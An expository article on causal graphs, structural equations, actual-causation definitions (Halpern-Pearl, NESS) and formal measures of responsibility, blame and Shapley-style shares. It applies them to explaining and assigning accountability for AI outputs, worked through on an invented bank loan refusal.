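# Causal models for explaining AI outputs and assigning responsibility for them

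## Causal graphs of AI systems and the three uses made of them

A causal model describes how the parts of a system affect one another, precisely enough that a person can work out what would happen if one of them changed. The study of such models in artificial intelligence owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a paper Pearl published in 1995.

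Causal graphs suit AI outputs because few of these outputs come from a single program. When a bank's software turns down a loan, one program has read the applicant's documents, another has scored the risk, a set of rules has been used to check for fraud, and an employee may have had the chance to step in. The applicant wants an explanation of the refusal. An engineer wants traceability, a way to follow the refusal back to the part, data and decision it came from. A regulator wants accountability, which means finding who must answer for the refusal. All three need to know which parts affected which, but a good answer for the engineer may be useless to the applicant or the regulator.

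### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables of a system and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. In Ganguly and colleagues' graph of university admissions, arrows run to the admission outcome from the applicant's qualification, choice of department, hobbies, address and race. Race also affects the outcome indirectly, through some of the other variables. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) point out in *Designing Accountable Systems* that leaving out an arrow between two variables is a strong assumption, because it rules out a causal connection between them.

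A structural causal model is a causal graph together with an equation for each variable that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. The model takes some values from outside and does not explain them. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example X = U + Y, where U is an outside variable. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the equation determines X from U and Y but cannot be rearranged to get Y from X.

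The direction starts to matter when someone intervenes. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes and lets the rest of the system respond. Formally, it replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In Halpern's example, setting Y to 4 changes X to 6, but setting X to 10 leaves Y at 3 because X is not a cause of Y.

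The context is the set of values that the outside variables took in a particular event. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, in which the context determines the value of every other variable. One solves first for the variables that depend only on the outside variables, then for the variables that depend on these, and so on to the output. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in the same event if something had been different. To evaluate it, one keeps the context fixed, makes the intervention and solves the equations again.

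Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. A bank is seeing when it notices more refusals among applicants with low recorded incomes. This pattern alone proves little, because a third factor can make two things rise together. Countries that eat more chocolate also win more Nobel prizes per head, for example, probably because they are richer. The bank is doing when it asks how the refusal rate would change if it raised every recorded income by a tenth. It is imagining when it asks whether an applicant it has already refused would have got the loan had the software read her income correctly. No amount of statistics on past refusals can answer this last question. It requires a structural causal model, or something that can stand in for one.

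### A refused loan

The example in this section and the next two is an invented bank. Its loan system has five variables, each either 0 or 1.

| Variable | Equals 1 when | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A | the document reader misreads the applicant's income | 1 |
| S | a learned scorer returns "high risk" | 1 |
| F | a hand-written fraud rule fires | 1 |
| H | a human reviewer overrides the refusal | 0 |
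| Y | the bank refuses the loan | 1 |

The model has two equations worth writing out:

S = f(A)

Y = (S or F) and not H

So the bank refuses the loan if the scorer returns "high risk" or the fraud rule fires, unless the reviewer overrides. The graph has four arrows. Two of them, from A to S and from S to Y, form a chain from the misread income to the refusal. The other two go directly to Y from F and H. The context fixes A, F and H.

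The function f is unknown. The scorer also uses the rest of the application, but the context fixes those inputs for this event, so f need only describe how the score responds to the misreading. The income was misread and the score was "high risk", so f(1) = 1. The record does not include f(0), the score the same applicant would have had if her income had been read correctly.

The missing arrows are also assumptions. The graph has no arrow from A to F because we assume that the fraud rule never uses the income figure. In a real bank, an engineer could check this by reading the rule.

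### The cause of one event, and why a log does not show it

Philosophers distinguish general causation from actual causation, which is the causation of a single event. Halpern illustrates general causation with "smoking causes lung cancer" and actual causation with the claim that a car's faulty brakes, rather than the rain or the drunken driver, caused this accident. The bank may know that misread incomes tend to produce refusals, which is a reason to repair the document reader. But that knowledge doesn't establish whether the misreading caused *this* refusal, since the fraud rule also fired.

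Kacianka and Pretschner use a general, forward-looking causal model to find the cause of a particular event. In their example, the model is that texting distracts drivers and distraction causes crashes. They add the facts of one crash, in which a driver named Alice was texting, and ask what caused it. This assumes that a model good for prediction is also good for finding the causes of past events. The assumption is easier to accept for software than for traffic, because the model's equations can be the code that actually ran. The next section sets out the formal test for when an event counts as an actual cause, which has proved surprisingly hard to define.

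A single event is usually recorded in a log, a list of what happened and when. Suppose the bank's log shows the document reader finishing at 9:14:02, the fraud rule at 9:14:03 and the scorer at 9:14:04. The log would look the same whether or not the scorer used the fraud rule's result. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* gives a precise definition of order in computer networks, in which one event precedes another only if it *can* causally affect it. Even this order shows only that one event could have influenced another.

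The difference now matters in practice for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for such agents, concludes that a person can follow the sequence of events from logs but needs a graph to analyse dependence. The graph links instructions and retrieved documents to the claims and actions that drew on them. *GraphTracer* (2025) describes a failed run in which methods that worked backwards through the steps in time order placed the fault at step 18, although it had begun at step 2. This example shows only that the mistake is possible; a later section covers how often such methods fail.

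### Why engineered systems are a favourable case

In most sciences nobody can observe a counterfactual. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a patient with gallbladder cancer who either receives chemotherapy or does not. The doctor sees only one outcome, so researchers rely on averages over many patients. By contrast, software engineers know how a program's parts are connected, because they or their colleagues built it. They can have the system log whatever they will later need to reconstruct the context, and they can often run the same event again with one thing changed to observe the counterfactual outcome.

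Programmers already intervene, in the strict sense, on the system itself when they debug. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) relies on fault injection, a technique for forcing a running program down a path it would not have taken. If an engineer suspects that a database query returned the wrong record, they make the query return the right one and check whether the program still crashes. If they suspect that two parts of the program accessed the same data at the same moment, they delay one of them.

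At least one controlled trial has tested how much this helps. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) describes a tool that looks for program runs likely to show a programmer what makes the difference between failure and success. The method was applicable to 71% of the defects in a standard collection of real software defects, and it could help a developer find the root cause of 77% of those, or a little over half of the whole collection. In an experiment with 37 developers, participants identified the cause 86% of the time with the tool and 80% with ordinary testing tools. The gain was modest, though from a high starting point, and these were ordinary programs in which a person had written every line.

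The claim that "the builders know the wiring" is truest of an AI system as it runs. The history of a trained model is harder to draw. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that a full record would cover the data, the starting model, how the training run actually went (which differs each time), and policy decisions such as the safety threshold used to choose which candidate model to put into use. Current tools capture only part of this graph, and the documents that developers publish about individual models and datasets do not combine into a single graph either.

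### The part nobody wrote

A learned component is a part of the system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour came from training and not from a programmer's instructions. Much of the above does not apply to it. Anyone with access can run it on any input, as often as they like. But while a programmer can read the condition that made the fraud rule fire, the scorer contains a great many fitted numbers, and nobody had reasons for its behaviour that they could have written down.

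*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed agent runs, cautiously assumes at first that every step depends on all the steps before it. Its software then logs far fewer dependencies. It records a tool's response as depending on the call that prompted it, and a reasoning step as depending on the previous reasoning step and any observations it refers to. The rule for tools follows from how the system is built, but the rule for reasoning steps is a convention. A language model can draw on text that it never mentions, so the logged graph may omit real dependencies.

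In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) grants that learned components are hard to understand mechanistically, but argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people can always study its purpose, its design, and its output for a given input. If a credit model has learned to use the quality of borrowers' clothes, which may well correlate with income, its operators should discover that in validation and reject the model. An operator who deploys a system without understanding it has made a choice, which Kroll calls malpractice.

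This is convincing as an argument about excuses, but it does not supply f. If the bank still has the same version of the scorer and the full application, it can find f(0) by running the scorer with the correct income, without understanding the network. If the vendor has since replaced the scorer, or the bank kept only the final score, f(0) stays unknown. The section after next works out the limits of what one can still conclude without it.

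### Explanation, traceability and accountability

An explanation answers a "why" question, which usually contains a comparison. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) formulates such questions using structural causal models. Kacianka and Pretschner repeat an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which a program labels a creature a spider rather than a beetle because it has eight legs instead of six. This helps a person in a way that a printout of the network's weights would not. Another kind of explanation identifies what was enough to produce the output. Hana Chockler, in a talk summarised by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues in *Accountable Software Systems*, presented a tool that searches for a small part of an image that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when the rest is hidden. Either kind of explanation can be correct and still leave out who chose the classifier,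 or why.

Traceability reaches further back in a system's history. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes, defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between things such as requirements, system elements and tests, especially where one came before another. Under a security guideline from NIST, the American standards agency, people should be able to trace an action to whoever it was taken for. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, sets a more demanding standard, which requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that the records explain why it behaves as it does and connect its mechanics to the goals of governance. For the refused loan, a list of the values of A, S, F and H would fall well short of this standard. The bank would also need to know which version of the scorer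 ran, what data its developers trained it on, who set the cut-off for "high risk", and what grounds anyone had for thinking it fit to judge borrowers. *From Traceability to Justifiability* observes that even a record of all this would not establish whether those grounds were good enough.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough on this definition, because a forum might never examine it.

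Lindberg (2009, *Accountability*) gives five conditions for accountability. There must be an agent who gives the account, a domain it covers, and a principal who receives it. The principal must also have the right to demand information and justification, and the right to punish a failure to provide them. A right to punish the decision itself is optional. So a bank that explained a bad refusal fully and promptly would have met Lindberg's core requirement, even if the regulator could not fine it for the refusal. Bovens also requires a forum that can judge the conduct and some prospect of consequences, which may be as informal as bad publicity.

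Lindberg also concludes that accountability requires standards for acceptable behaviour and evidence to compare against them, and that an agent who has no discretion and only carries out someone else's will cannot legitimately be held accountable. The bank's reviewer could be such an agent. If she has ten seconds per file and a manager who disapproves of overrides, H = 0 is weak evidence about her judgement. Kroll (2020), in *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people in that position, who are present mainly to take the blame when the system fails.

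Causation is necessary for accountability for an outcome, as Kacianka and Pretschner argue, because an agent whose actions could not have influenced the outcome cannot be accountable for it. This gives a causal graph a definite use even when the equations are missing: if no path of arrows leads from a party's actions to the refusal, that party drops out of the inquiry. (A bank can still be accountable for keeping poor records when no harm came of it, but then it answers for its conduct and not for an outcome.)

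Causation is not sufficient for responsibility, because a structural causal model may not include any people. Suppose the misread income was a cause of the refusal. The document reader cannot owe anyone an explanation, but its vendor might if it had promised a certain accuracy, and the bank might if it had a duty to check the figures before relying on them. Whether either had such an obligation, and to whom, depends on contracts and law, so rerunning the software cannot settle it.

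## Formal definitions of cause, responsibility and blame

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers use this test, and programmers use it whenever they change one thing and rerun a program. In a structural causal model, applying the test means evaluating a single counterfactual.

### Where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, the only cause of the loan refusal is, strangely, the inaction of the reviewer, because only an override would have gotten the applicant her loan. If the scorer had returned "low risk", the fraud rule would still have produced a refusal. If the fraud rule had not fired, the score would have been enough. Reading the income correctly could at best have changed the score, so it would not have prevented the refusal either.

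The loan is a case of overdetermination, because two events were each enough for the outcome and removing either one would not change it. The but-for test also fails under preemption. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so without Suzy's throw his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

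### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's modification of 2015 is simpler than both. Under it, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets three conditions:

- *Occurrence.* The events in X and the outcome all happened.
- *Difference.* There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds the variables in W at the values they actually had and changes the events in X, the outcome no longer happens.
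- *Minimality.* No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, with M for the model, u for the context and φ for the outcome, the difference condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where x′ stands for the new values of X and w for the actual values of W. Without minimality, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. When X is a single event and W is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test. The older versions also let one set W to values that its variables never had, and needed a further condition to block absurd results.

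To apply this to the rocks, Halpern uses five variables: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS).

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set BT to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

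The argument that Billy's throw was not a cause relies on an odd world, in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses anyway. Halpern defends this by saying that the argument appeals only to facts about the actual event, namely that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. A model without SH and BH would leave those facts out and treat the two children alike. In that model, only the two throws together would be a cause. Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause", and observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

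Applying the definition can take a lot of computation. To show that one event is a cause, somebody has to find a suitable set W. This can be done by hand for the loan, which has five variables, but with forty other variables there are about a trillion sets to try. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Causes made up of several events are harder, because one must also show that no smaller set of events would do, and the two older definitions are harder still. The auditing system for groups of AI agents in *AUDITA* (2026) tries every combination, but only within a limited slice of the record around an incident. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method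 common in game-playing programs, to look for causes without trying every combination.

### The lawyers' NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a different remedy for overdetermination in the 1980s. Under his NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without that event. The high-risk score is a cause because the score and the absence of an override were together enough for the refusal, while the absence of an override alone was not. By the same reasoning, the fraud rule and the reviewer's inaction are also causes.

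This is close to how many people would describe the case, and it avoids the awkward phrase "part of a cause". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright opposes counterfactual accounts of causation and doubts attempts to formalise the subject with structural equations, but it argues that NESS can still be written in such equations. The two approaches are closer than that dispute suggests. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gave conditions under which a NESS-style test and the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time agree, and these conditions held in every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

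The formal version of NESS also has a flaw, which is that it can count a failure to act as a cause when it shouldn't. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes two assassins, the first slightly faster. If the first shoots, the victim collapses and the second bullet misses. If the first does not shoot, his bullet does not hit, so the second bullet does and the victim dies. Each link in this second chain passes the NESS test, so the first assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of death. Beckers fixes this by adding a counterfactual condition, which requires that another action was available that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim along part of that path, so the failure to shoot no longer counts as a cause.

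### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these tests only determine whether an event is a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern defined a degree of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed before the outcome depends on the event, or 0 if the event is not a cause.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch sides before any one voter can decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has degree 1. If the vote is 1001–0, each voter has degree 1/501. Chockler and Halpern also suggest a use in engineering, where a part has degree 1 for a system's success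 if the system would fail without it.

For the modified definition, the usual form is

degree = 1 / (size of the cause + size of the set held fixed)

with the largest value taken if an event belongs to several causes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a version for agents who act repeatedly, in which the 1 on top becomes the number of the agent's own decisions in the cause. In the 11–0 election any six voters form a cause, since six must switch for the winner to lose, so the answer is again 1/6. But the two forms do not always match. Suzy's degree is 1 under the 2004 formula, because nothing has to change from its actual value, and 1/2 under the later one, because one has to hold BH fixed. Chockler and Halpern themselves would give her 1/2 if one refuses to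 consider a world where Billy's accurate throw misses.

Degrees of responsibility assume that the facts and the equations are known. The degree of blame allows for what the agent could have known before acting. One lists the situations the agent considered possible, each a model with a context, and averages the degree of responsibility over them:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

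Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each marksman has degree of blame 1/10. In another example, a patient dies from a drug's side effect that the doctor had never heard of. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if calculated from the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer for the family would argue for using the second set of beliefs, but the formal definition does not specify which set to use.

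### The refused loan, solved

Under the modified definition and the later formula, the loan comes out as follows.

| Event | But-for cause? | Under the modified definition | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer does not override (H = 0) | Yes | A cause by itself | 1 |
| Scorer returns "high risk" (S = 1) | No | Part of a cause, with F | 1/2 |
| Fraud rule fires (F = 1) | No | Part of a cause, with S | 1/2 |
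| Income misread (A = 1), if f(0) = 0 | No | Part of a cause, with F | 1/2 |
| Income misread (A = 1), if f(0) = 1 | No | Not part of any cause | 0 |

Setting H to 1 is enough to grant the loan, so H = 0 is a cause of size one with nothing held fixed. Setting only S or only F to 0 does not grant the loan, but setting both to 0 does. S = 1 and F = 1 together are therefore a minimal cause of size two, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

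To find the misread income's degree of responsibility, we set A and F to 0 together, which makes the score f(0). If f(0) = 0, the applicant gets her loan, and since neither change would have been enough alone, A has degree 1/2. If f(0) = 1, the scorer would have rated her high risk on her true income too, and no setting of the other variables makes the refusal depend on the misreading. So whether the document reader has any responsibility for this refusal depends entirely on what the learned component would have output for an input it never received.

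The reviewer's degree of responsibility of 1 means only that her action alone would have changed the result, though many readers will find it unfair. If the bank had also given a branch manager the power to override the decision, and the model included him, his inaction would have degree 1 too. The formula does not account for duty, so it cannot distinguish an employee whose job was to check the file from one who merely had the password.

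A degree of blame can exceed the degree of responsibility. Suppose the vendor of the document reader should have assigned probability 0.6 to a misreading like this one turning a low-risk score into a high-risk one, and probability 0.05 to the fraud rule firing on the same applicant. Assume that the two events are independent and that nobody overrides. If the misreading changes the score and the fraud rule does not fire, the misreading is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1. If the rule also fires, the degree is 1/2. The vendor's degree of blame is therefore 0.6 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2) = 0.585. This is higher than the degree of responsibility in the actual event, 1/2, because the fraud rule happened to fire and the vendor had no reason to count on that. The calculation does not require f(0) either, but somebody must be able to defend the 0.6.

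### Knowledge, cost and intention

Chockler and Halpern left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and said that moral judgement needs both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply them. Their degree of blameworthiness starts from δ, the amount by which the agent's action *a* raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative *a′*. They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

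blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

The degree of blameworthiness is the largest value of this across all the alternatives. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less weight cost receives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, δ is 1, but if the cost of dying is close to N, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0. The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely have thought an accident unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability the driver should have assigned.

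Suppose the reviewer had reason to think that one flagged applicant in ten would repay, and let the outcome be that the bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid. Then δ = 0.1. If her manager's disapproval gives an override a cost of 6 and N = 10, her blameworthiness is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, whereas her degree of responsibility for the refusal was 1. With N = 100, her blameworthiness would be 0.094. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. The reduction in her blameworthiness does not automatically become blame for the manager. To assess his blame, the model needs a variable for his conduct.

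They define intention by asking what the agent would have done if the action could not have changed the outcome. Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is lunching with Sibella. Louis would not have planted it if it could not have affected whether Rufus died, so he intended to affect that outcome. He would still have planted it if it could not have affected whether Sibella died, so he did not intend her death, although he caused it. The test assumes that the agent has preferences over outcomes, so it can apply to the bank's reviewer but not to its hand-written fraud rule.

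This approach has difficulty with groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each is right that his own restraint would achieve little, so each has low blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock. But if the group is treated as a single agent, its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to assign the group's blameworthiness to its members.

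Beckers considers the same problem for a firing squad whose members all expect the prisoner to die whatever they do. No member's shot raises the probability of death, so under a rule based only on that probability, none of them is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Beckers instead proposes that an agent who caused the outcome is responsible if some other action would have made the outcome less likely. If no action would have done so, the agent is still responsible if some other action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. A squad member who could have held fire is responsible under the second condition.

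Another of Beckers's cases shows why the order of the steps matters. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. Because of the wiring, turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain but lowers the probability that he will count as its cause from 0.6 to 0.4. An agent who cared only about not being a cause of the explosion would turn it on. For AI systems, Beckers treats any action that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control. Beckers intends this notion of agency to be thin, because responsibility in this sense comes before blame and does not amount to it.

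### The choice of variables

Every judgment above depends on the causal model someone chose. Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire, where a lightning strike and an arsonist's match were each enough to burn the forest down. In the simplest model, the lightning and the match are a cause only together. Adding variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both makes each a cause by itself. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, arguing that people who add such variables care how the fire came about.

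The loan is just as sensitive. Suppose the bank's program looks at the score first and turns to the fraud rule's result only if the score is acceptable. Let D mean that the fraud rule was decisive:

D = F and not S

Y = (S or D) and not H

The bank reaches the same decision as before for every combination of S, F and H. But if D is held at 0, its value in the actual event, and S is set to 0, the applicant gets her loan. The score is now a cause by itself, still with degree 1/2, and the fraud rule's degree drops from 1/2 to 0, so the case has changed from overdetermination to preemption.

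This objection is weaker for engineered systems, because the two models describe different programs and an engineer can read the code to see which one ran, which nobody can do for a forest fire. But the degrees of responsibility also depend on how finely the modeller divides the system. If the bank has two fraud rules and both flag the applicant, three events must change before she gets her loan, and the scorer's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. That is reasonable if the rules are separate checks. If they are one check that a programmer happened to write in two lines, the scorer's vendor is assigned less responsibility only because of how someone else wrote the code.

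An agent can also lower its own degree of responsibility by having a back-up plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity. If he had no further plans, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would otherwise have poisoned the water at the second opportunity, the calculation has to hold that later decision fixed, and his degree falls to 1/2. They propose a family of formulas that don't count an agent's own decisions among the things held fixed, which restores his degree to 1.

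### Rival definitions

The definitions can lead to different answers even when the variables are agreed. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, killing the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the older definitions, while under the modified definition the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older ones, the smaller polluter's status depends on whether the larger could have dumped some intermediate amount. Halpern does not claim to know the right answer, but suggests that the smaller company may still deserve some blame because it could not be sure how much the other would dump.

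The modified definition also seems plainly wrong in some cases. In an example Beckers adapts from Halpern and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C, who shoots only if B does not, kills the prisoner. The prisoner would have survived if A had not loaded the gun and B had decided to shoot, but not if only one of them had acted differently. The definition therefore counts A's loading the gun as part of a cause, even though nobody fired it. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching puts poison in the wine instead. With the poison held fixed in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote.

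Triantafyllou and colleagues checked how often this matters by simulating Goofspiel, a card game often used to test learning agents. In a version with twelve actions per game, most games had at least two actions that counted as parts of causes even though the agent would have faced a different situation in the counterfactual world. When they corrected for these problems, the maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. These changes are large, but they come from a game in which players respond to each other at every turn.

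Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, but he proves that the three Halpern-Pearl definitions agree in some cases. Any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three, and anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. An investigator can therefore apply several definitions and check whether a party's status changes. In the original loan model, the reviewer, the scorer and the fraud rule are all causes or parts of causes under the Halpern-Pearl definitions and under NESS. The document reader's status depends on f(0) under every one of these definitions, so this missing fact about the scorer matters more here than the choice of definition.

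### Dividing blame into shares

The degrees in the loan add up to 2.5 if f(0) = 0 and to 2 otherwise. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6. A degree measures how near an event was to making the difference, and several events can be equally near. *AUDITA* states that its degrees "need not sum to one". This is a problem only for someone who needs shares, for example to split a compensation bill. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes weights that must account for the whole harm. Any part not assigned to individual parties in the deployment chain counts as "residual institutional responsibility".

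Such a remainder can be the whole amount. Without the reviewer in the loan example, neither the scorer nor the fraud rule could have prevented the refusal on its own. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use the term "responsibility gap" for outcomes that break a rule when no single agent could have prevented them. They study whether identifying agents responsible for the gap itself can close it, and how to decide how many levels of responsibility are enough.

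The best-known way to produce shares is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could join. In the loan example, leaving the document reader aside, the scorer, the fraud rule and the reviewer can be corrected one at a time in six possible orders. The correction that gets the applicant her loan is the reviewer's in four orders, the scorer's in one and the fraud rule's in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively.

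*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this to outcomes that depend on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had both braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, leaving a 0.12 chance of a crash. The cars share responsibility for the other 0.88, which was avoidable. The first car's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the risk if it is counted before the second car's, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it is counted after. The first car's share is the average, 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. The car more likely to stop bears more responsibility because its braking would have reduced the risk more.

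Mu and Najib prove that these shares add up to the avoidable risk, that equal contributors get equal shares and that non-contributors get nothing. They also state, incorrectly, that an agent's responsibility cannot fall when the outcome is widened to include more cases, provided that the wider outcome is avoidable. For example, if a single car has a serious collision with a lorry when swerving would have led to a minor collision with probability 0.9 and no collision otherwise, its responsibility is 1 for a serious collision but 0.1 for a collision of any kind.

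Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, look at teams whose members make a series of decisions. The quantity they divide is the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the one it did achieve. Among the properties they would like a method to have are these:

- *Efficiency.* The blame adds up to the whole loss.
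- *Symmetry.* Agents who contribute equally get equal blame.
- *Invariance.* An agent whose correction would never help gets none.
- *Rationality.* No group gets more blame than the loss it could have avoided while everyone else behaved as they did.
- *Performance monotonicity.* An agent never gets more blame for behaving in a way that does at least as well for the team, given what the others do.

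The Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and invariance, but not the other two properties. It fails rationality in the loan example without the reviewer, where the scorer and the fraud rule get 1/2 each, though neither could have avoided any of the loss alone.

The Shapley value's failure on performance monotonicity is more troubling, because a team that used it to train or pay its members would be rewarding mistakes. Suppose an agent can play safe, which earns its team 1 whatever its partner does, or rely on the partner, which earns 10 if the partner does its job and 0 if not. When the partner does not do its job, playing safe is the better choice. Yet the Shapley value gives the agent 4.5 units of blame for playing safe and only 0.5 for relying on the partner, because playing safe ruled out the joint success worth 10. In an experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent steered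 across a grid while a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The Shapley value did not give the second agent the least blame when it planned with a correct understanding of its partner.

No formula can fix this completely, because Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method has efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their method, average participation, lacks efficiency. It calculates the loss that each possible group could have avoided, splits it equally among the members who matter, and averages over the groups. In the example above, the agent's blame is 1.5 for playing safe and 2 for relying on its partner, which is the right order. But when the agent plays safe, the method assigns only 3 of the 9 units lost, so anyone who has to recover the full amount must find the other 6 elsewhere.

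They also consider cases where investigators know the agents' behaviour only roughly. In their simulations, treating the best estimate of that behaviour as true typically gave an agent more blame than it deserved, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their alternative calculates each agent's blame under every behaviour consistent with the evidence and assigns the lowest figure. It is named after William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. No agent then gets more blame than it would with full information, and the total blame assigned shrinks as the evidence gets worse. The same rule gives the document reader, whose degree is either 1/2 or 0, a degree of 0 until somebody establishes f(0).

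## What can be inferred when a component's inner workings are unknown

The document reader's part in the loan refusal depends on f(0), the score the applicant would have received on her true income. An engineer can rerun the scorer to learn about f(0), but how much she can learn depends mostly on whether the scorer always gives the same score for the same input.

### A component that always gives the same answer

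Suppose the applicant earns 42,000 a year but the document reader recorded 24,000. If the scorer is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, an engineer can resubmit the applicant's file with 42,000 and read off f(0). The engineer can then use the bank's equations to determine whether the misreading was part of a cause. The result is exact, and the number of fitted values in the scorer doesn't matter because the equations use only its output. The method also works for several closed boxes in a row, since the engineer can pass each one's new output to the next.

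Rerunning a scorer with a different income can show that its output changes, but not why. One scorer might return "low risk" at 42,000 because the applicant can now afford the repayments. Another might do so because it has learned to treat a mismatch between income and occupation as a sign of fraud, and 24,000 was implausibly low for her stated occupation. Both give the same f(0) and f(1), so the document reader has the same degree of responsibility in each case, but the applicant should get a different explanation. An engineer could tell the two scorers apart by also changing the occupation, but only after thinking that it might matter.

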